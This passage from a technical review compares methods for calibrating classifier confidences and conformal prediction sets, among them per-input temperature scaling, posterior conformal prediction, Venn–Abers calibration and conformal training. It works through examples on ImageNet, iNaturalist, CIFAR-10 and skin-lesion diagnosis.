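| ImageNet, uncorrected | 2.41 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet, temperature scaling | 2.49 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| ImageNet, one temperature for CMCE | 5.82 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet, temperature per input | 2.87 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| iNaturalist 2021, uncorrected | 49.73 | 5.55 | 9.61 |
| iNaturalist 2021, temperature scaling | 13.16 | 0.28 | 4.64 |
| iNaturalist 2021, one temperature for CMCE | 12.70 | 0.13 | 4.75 |
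| iNaturalist 2021, temperature per input | 7.45 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The conformal method enforces a low α-CMCE and has the lowest throughout. Its ECE is lower than that of temperature scaling only on iNaturalist, which has 10,000 species. Even that comparison is unreliable, because the ECE after temperature scaling varied by about 8 points between random splits of the data. A single number fitted to thousands of images should hardly vary, so the baseline may have had a fitting problem. The conformal results are also the best of 16 combinations of score, threshold rule and α, with a different combination for each dataset.

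Methods that calibrate each class separately did much worse on iNaturalist. Isotonic regression, applied to one class at a time, cut accuracy from 78% to 45% because many species had no examples in the data used for fitting.

The class-wise ECE results contain almost no information. This measure averages over K classes whose errors sum to at most 2, so it can't exceed 2/K, which is 0.02 for CIFAR-100 and 0.0002 for iNaturalist. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it rounds to 0.00 before and after nearly every correction. The CMCE has a related weakness. With 10,000 classes, each photograph has 10,000 lists, and only one of them contains just the top label. Most of the others have a total probability close to 1 and contain the true label, so the CMCE can be 0.13 even when the ECE is 12.70.

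### One confidence for every one-label set

The algorithm is based on the argument that prediction sets with exact coverage for each input would reveal the true probabilities. Conformal sets have only marginal coverage, as Kazantsev and colleagues acknowledge. The effect of this gap is easiest to see in sets with one label, because the algorithm gives each a confidence of exactly 1 − α.

Suppose two kinds of photograph are equally common, with true label probabilities of (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) and (0.65, 0.25, 0.10), and a network predicts these probabilities exactly. A LAC threshold of 0.35 gives every photograph a one-label set, and marginal coverage is 80%. With an 80% target, the algorithm changes both confidences to 0.80. The α-CMCE falls from 12.5 points to zero and the ECE stays at zero, but the new confidence differs from the true probability by 15 points for every photograph.

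Something like this appears to happen on CIFAR-10. The next table is for a network that classifies 94% of the images correctly, with LAC sets and a single threshold. Log loss is the usual training loss, and lower is better.

| Correction | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.254 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.01 | 0.193 |
| Temperature per input, α = 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.200 |
| Temperature per input, α = 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.282 |
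| Temperature per input, α = 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.270 |
| Temperature per input, α = 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.388 |

At α = 0.05, most images should have a one-label set and therefore a confidence of 0.95. That is close to the network's accuracy, so the ECE is close to zero. But the log loss is worse than with no correction, because the confidence no longer separates easy images from hard ones. At α = 0.2, about four fifths of the images get a confidence of 0.80, although the network is nearly always right on them. This gap accounts for most of the ECE of 0.18.

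The correction can do more damage with APS. If an overconfident forecast of (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) has the prediction set {nevus, melanoma}, correcting it to a 90% target gives about (0.75, 0.15, 0.10). The ECE of the same network rose from 0.04 to 0.30 with APS, a single threshold and α = 0.1.

The method probably works better with many classes because set sizes then vary. A larger set produces a flatter forecast, so hard images keep a lower confidence than easy ones. But with a single threshold, the correction can't distinguish lesions that share a forecast.

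The marginal guarantee does not always hold either. Kazantsev and colleagues state that H(x) equals C(x) after the correction and therefore inherits its coverage, but this equality fails in step 2 when C(x) contains every label. With too few threshold cases, every conformal set is full, so the algorithm returns every forecast unchanged, however bad it is. Full sets are rare when there are many classes and plenty of data, so this hardly affects the experiments.

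### Matching the set to the confidence

The opposite strategy keeps the stated probability and adjusts the prediction set to match it. In *Posterior Conformal Prediction*, Zhang and Candès (2026) construct sets whose target coverage for each photograph is the network's confidence. If the confidence is 0.6, for example, the set should contain the true label 60% of the time.

Because exact forecasts hardly ever repeat, they blur the forecast first. For the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the method draws m labels at random with these probabilities. Ten draws might produce six nevi, three melanomas and one keratosis. The largest share, 60%, becomes the target. Each threshold case then receives a weight equal to the probability that its own forecast would have produced the same draws:

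weight = f_nevus⁶ × f_melanoma³ × f_keratosis¹.

A threshold case with the forecast (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has 0.67 times the weight of a case with the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and one with (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) has 0.04 times that weight. The threshold is the 60% quantile of the weighted APS scores. With 100 draws in the same proportions, the relative weight of 0.67 would fall to 0.02. More draws make the comparison stricter but leave fewer threshold cases with much influence.

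Zhang and Candès prove that, among cases with the same random draws, coverage is at least the largest share in those draws. This holds even if the forecasts are wrong, because the method adjusts the prediction set to compensate. If a network is right on 75% of the cases where its confidence is 0.9, the method adds labels until the sets cover 90% of those cases. If the network is instead right on 80% of the cases where its confidence is 0.6, lowering coverage to 60% requires returning an empty set for a quarter of those cases.

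The experiments applied the method to 10,015 images of skin lesions in seven classes, using a convolutional network and a much less well calibrated logistic regression. For both classifiers, coverage stayed close to the stated confidence across its whole range. Isotonic regression, applied to the probabilities in the usual way, failed to calibrate the logistic regression. When the network's confidence was 0.9 or lower, its sets usually held one label, so the confidence also described the accuracy of the diagnosis. The sets needed extra labels at higher confidences, and more often for the logistic regression. If a doctor then sees "95%" next to two diagnoses, it refers to the chance that either one is correct, not the chance that the first one is.

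### Changing the stated level

Braun and colleagues propose an even smaller change: leave both the forecast and the set as they are, and print an estimated coverage h(x) next to the set instead of 1 − α. The estimate comes from their second model, which predicts for every input whether the set contains the true label. In the earlier example of two kinds of lesion that share a forecast, the set {nevus, melanoma} would be printed with "100%" for kind A and "80%" for kind B, if the second model can tell the two kinds apart.

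The statement is an estimate with no guarantee. In most of the image tests described earlier, the second model's probabilities were worse than the constant target, so printing h(x) would have made the statements worse.

Both proposals can give a user a short set at a modest level, such as one diagnosis at 70%, instead of a longer list at 90%. Which is better depends on what the user does with the list. Zhang and Candès describe someone who picks a film at random from a list of recommendations. This person would pick their favourite 70% of the time from a one-film list with 70% coverage, but only about 23% of the time (0.9 ÷ 4) from a four-film list with 90% coverage. If a user can instead recognize the right item with probability s whenever it is in the list, the long list succeeds with probability 0.9 × s and is better once s exceeds 0.78.

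If a doctor orders one test for each diagnosis on the list, the long list requires three extra tests per patient and catches the true diagnosis in 20 more patients out of 100. That is 15 extra tests for each additional diagnosis caught. This is a small burden if the diagnosis is melanoma and the test is a biopsy, but a large one if the alternatives are harmless conditions with the same treatment. Unlike the long list, the short list also lets a clinic send every patient with a stated level below 80% to a specialist. All of this assumes that the 70% is accurate for patients like the one being tested. If it is a rough guess from a weak second model, the longer list is safer, because at least its average coverage is guaranteed.

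### Calibrating a prediction and covering conditional on it

*Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (Van der Laan and Alaa, 2024) corrects both the forecast and the prediction interval for numerical outcomes, such as a patient's medical costs, and checks them on the same groups of cases. Each group contains all cases that receive the same prediction. Within each group, the prediction should equal the average outcome, and the interval should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α.

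Their method builds on Venn–Abers calibration, which Vovk and Ivan Petej introduced for two classes. The two-class version is short enough to work by hand. Suppose a network tells melanomas from nevi, and four threshold cases have melanoma probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their true labels are nevus, melanoma, nevus and melanoma, or 0, 1, 0 and 1. A new photograph has a probability of 0.5. One adds it to the data twice, once with each possible label, and fits a non-decreasing step function each time:

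- Added as a nevus, the labels in order are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. The middle three violate the order, so the fit replaces them with their average, 1/3.
- Added as a melanoma, the labels are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, and the middle three become 2/3.

The result is the pair (1/3, 2/3). Whichever fit used the true label is exactly calibrated on average over draws of the data, because the fitted value in each step equals the share of melanomas there, and the new case is equally likely to be any of the cases in that step. The user doesn't know which fit used the true label, so they receive both numbers. With more data, the pair narrows to almost a single value. The method avoids the impossibility result of Gupta and colleagues by merging cases into steps and by returning more than one number.

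For numerical outcomes, van der Laan and Alaa repeat the fit for each possible outcome y. They compare the distance between y and the fitted prediction with the distances for the other cases in the same step, and keep y if its distance is not among the largest. A step typically contains roughly n^(2/3) cases, or about 100 out of 1,000, which is enough for a fairly stable interval. In their experiments on real data, calibrating the predictions also made the intervals more efficient, since an interval around a biased prediction must be wide enough to compensate for the bias. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, object that the method is computationally intensive and that in practice one can only approximate its intervals.

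Van der Laan and Alaa (2025), in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*, extend the calibration half of the approach to other kinds of prediction, including quantiles. Part of the approach carries over to classes, and some of it becomes easier. A calibrated average doesn't show how widely numerical outcomes scatter around it, so the interval needs its own guarantee. For classes, a fully calibrated forecast already gives the coverage of each set, so the only remaining step is to adjust the sets to reach the target coverage.

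The step function is hard to extend to three or more classes because it requires predictions that can be ordered on a single scale, and forecasts for that many classes have no such order. Each class can be treated separately, but this requires data for every class. Kazantsev and colleagues found that applying Venn–Abers calibration this way on ImageNet, with about seven images per class for fitting, raised the ECE from 2.4% to 23.9%. They could not apply it on iNaturalist.

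Confidence, however, is a single number, and the top label is either correct or incorrect. One could therefore fit the step function to confidence and set a separate conformal threshold within each step. Two fits would be enough, without approximation, because each candidate label either is the top label or is not. The same exchangeability argument would then give a calibrated confidence and coverage conditional on that confidence. It would still not determine how the remaining probability divides among the other classes.

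### Training the network on its scores

All these corrections start from a trained network. *Training Uncertainty-Aware Classifiers with Conformalized Deep Learning* (Einbinder, Romano and colleagues, 2022) had earlier tried to build coverage into the network itself. It uses the randomized APS score, which is uniform at every input when computed from the true probabilities, as the section on proofs explained. Coverage at an input is exact for every α if and only if the score is uniform there, because exact coverage means that the score is at most 1 − α with probability 1 − α.

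A training algorithm can't check this at each input, because every training image comes with only one label. Einbinder and colleagues therefore pool the scores. They divide the training data into two halves and minimize

(1 − λ) × log loss on one half + λ × largest gap between the distribution of scores and the uniform one on the other half,

with λ = 0.2 in their simulations. Computing the gap involves sorting and ranking, which they replace with smooth approximations so that ordinary gradient methods work. The gap at a score of 1 − α is the difference between the coverage of the randomized set and 1 − α. The penalty is thus the largest α-CMCE over all levels, apart from the randomization, and the loss pursues cumulative mass calibration years before the term existed.

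It again enforces a marginal property. A network that ignores the image and always forecasts the overall class frequencies has perfectly uniform pooled scores. Scores can also be uniform when pooled but not within groups. If the scores lie between 0 and 0.5 for the easy half of the images and between 0.5 and 1 for the hard half, a threshold of 0.9 covers every easy image and 80% of the hard ones. The log loss has to keep the network away from such solutions, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

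The combination helped in practice. Einbinder and colleagues partly obscured a fifth of the CIFAR-10 test images and set conformal thresholds for 90% marginal coverage. They compared their loss with the ordinary log loss, the focal loss, which puts more weight on hard cases, and a hybrid loss that rewards small sets. They trained the networks on 45,000 images and stopped when accuracy on separate data was highest. Each cell below gives the result for intact images, then for obscured ones.

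| Training loss | Coverage | Average set size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform scores | 90%, 87% | 1.41, 6.09 | 81%, 35% |
| Small sets (hybrid) | 91%, 86% | 1.38, 5.30 | 83%, 37% |
| Log loss | 92%, 81% | 1.50, 5.05 | 82%, 36% |
| Focal loss | 93%, 77% | 1.91, 4.25 | 77%, 34% |

The new loss raised coverage of the obscured images by six percentage points compared with the log loss. It beat the hybrid loss by only one point, and its prediction sets for obscured images were larger. Without early stopping, its lead over the hybrid loss looks much larger, because it covered 90% of obscured images, against 81% for the hybrid loss and 84% for the log loss. But by then the other networks had overfitted, and the log-loss network's accuracy on intact images had fallen from 82% to 68%.

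Training for uniform scores also changed the stated probabilities. For one obscured photograph of a dog, the network trained with the log loss gave "deer" a probability of 0.99, whereas the one trained for uniform scores gave "dog" 0.34 and "cat" 0.32. In simulations where the true probabilities were known, the new loss produced forecasts closer to them than the log loss did.

On records of credit card customers, about 22% of whom defaulted, Einbinder and colleagues applied the penalty to each class separately. With an 80% target and early stopping, coverage of the defaulters was 52%, compared with 42% for the log loss and 53% for the hybrid. This was still far below the target, and class-wise thresholds would have guaranteed 80% without retraining. The method also took about 20 hours to train on CIFAR-10 instead of 11, and its advantage shrank when there were few training images.

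### What each approach changes

The corrections to a finished network differ in what they do to the same photographs. Consider a group for which a network gives nevus a confidence of 0.90, although nevus is right 75% of the time and melanoma, its second choice, 15% of the time. The marginal target is 80%, and the standard set is {nevus}. With plenty of data and an accurate second model, the results would be:

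| Approach | Confidence in nevus | Prediction set | Stated coverage | True coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.90 | {nevus} | 80% | 75% |
| Temperature per input | 0.80 | {nevus} | 80% | 75% |
| Level-adaptive set | 0.90 | {nevus, melanoma} | 90% | 90% |
| Estimated coverage | 0.90 | {nevus} | 75% | 75% |
| Self-calibration, applied to confidence | 0.75 | {nevus}, with melanoma added in one third of cases | 80% | 80% |

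The table has no row for training for uniform scores because that method produces a different network, whose forecasts for this group could be better or worse. The temperature per input moves the confidence towards the marginal target, which happens to be closer to the truth in this example. Level-adaptive sets and estimated coverage make the statement about the set accurate but leave the confidence wrong. Self-calibration corrects both, but the published method is for predicting numbers, and the version for confidence in the last row is extrapolated from it.
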